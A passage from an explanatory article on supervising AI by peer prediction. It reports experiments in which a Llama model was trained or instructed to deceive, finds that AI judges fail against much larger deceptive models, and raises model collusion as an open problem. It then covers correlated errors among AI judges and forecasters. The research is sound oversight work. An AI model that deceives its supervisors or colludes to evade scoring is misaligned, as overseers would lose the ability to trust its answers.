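Qiu, Carroll and Allen therefore proved a weaker result for models and predictors whose priors vary but come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately the best policy if there are enough of both, though the number that guarantees this can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, and neither seeing another answer nor switching to another prior changes a probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. By their formula, about 1,500 models and as many predictors are enough to ensure with 95% probability that no participant could gain more than 0.1 by being dishonest.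 Smaller groups may also work, since the formula gives a sufficient number but not necessarily the minimum.

The researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions on 85 subjects. A predictor about one-sixtieth their size scored the answers, and the researchers trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. This training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Asking an AI judge to rate the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the predictor.

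They also measured how well each method's scores distinguished models told to be honest from models told to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the AI judge, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Peer prediction doesn't require a weak model to judge whether a persuasive answer is true, only to detect how answers relate to each other.

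This is the most encouraging result for the case where the AI system knows more than its supervisor. But the models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters in the test of deception. They deceived because the researchers told them to, not because they had learned to exploit the score. The theorems cover a single model that deviates while the rest stay honest, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen leave collusion as an open problem.

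### When models share a mistake

Models can agree on something false without colluding. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question and four share a misconception. The predictor initially gives each answer a probability of 50%. After seeing one model's answer, it raises the probability that another model will give the same answer to 80% and lowers the probability of the opposite answer to 20%. Each of the four mistaken models then scores 3 ln(0.8/0.5) + ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.49, while the correct model scores 4 ln(0.2/0.5), or −3.67. Training on these scores would teach the misconception. The theorem still holds, because all five models honestly reported what they believed.

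Shared mistakes appear to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time in one collection of test results and 42% in another, about double the baseline or more. Closely related models agreed more, but so did more accurate ones. Replacing weak AI raters with better ones might therefore reduce mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing answers.

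*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated what this means for a panel of AI judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula, a panel with this correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6, however many judges it had. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

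Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged.

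Asking one model many times helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from the same model varied almost independently around that model's average, so averaging more of them would reduce the random variation but not the model's usual error on the question. Those usual errors correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, so a buyer could not have solved the problem just by choosing different families. Similar training text or the questions themselves could explain the shared errors. Mistakes in the answer key explained little.

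A buyer who relies on consensus among AI models can get worse answers than the best single model would give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the votes could not show which one was right. The paper concludes that greater reliability has to come from better individual models or from outside sources they can consult, not from agreement among them.
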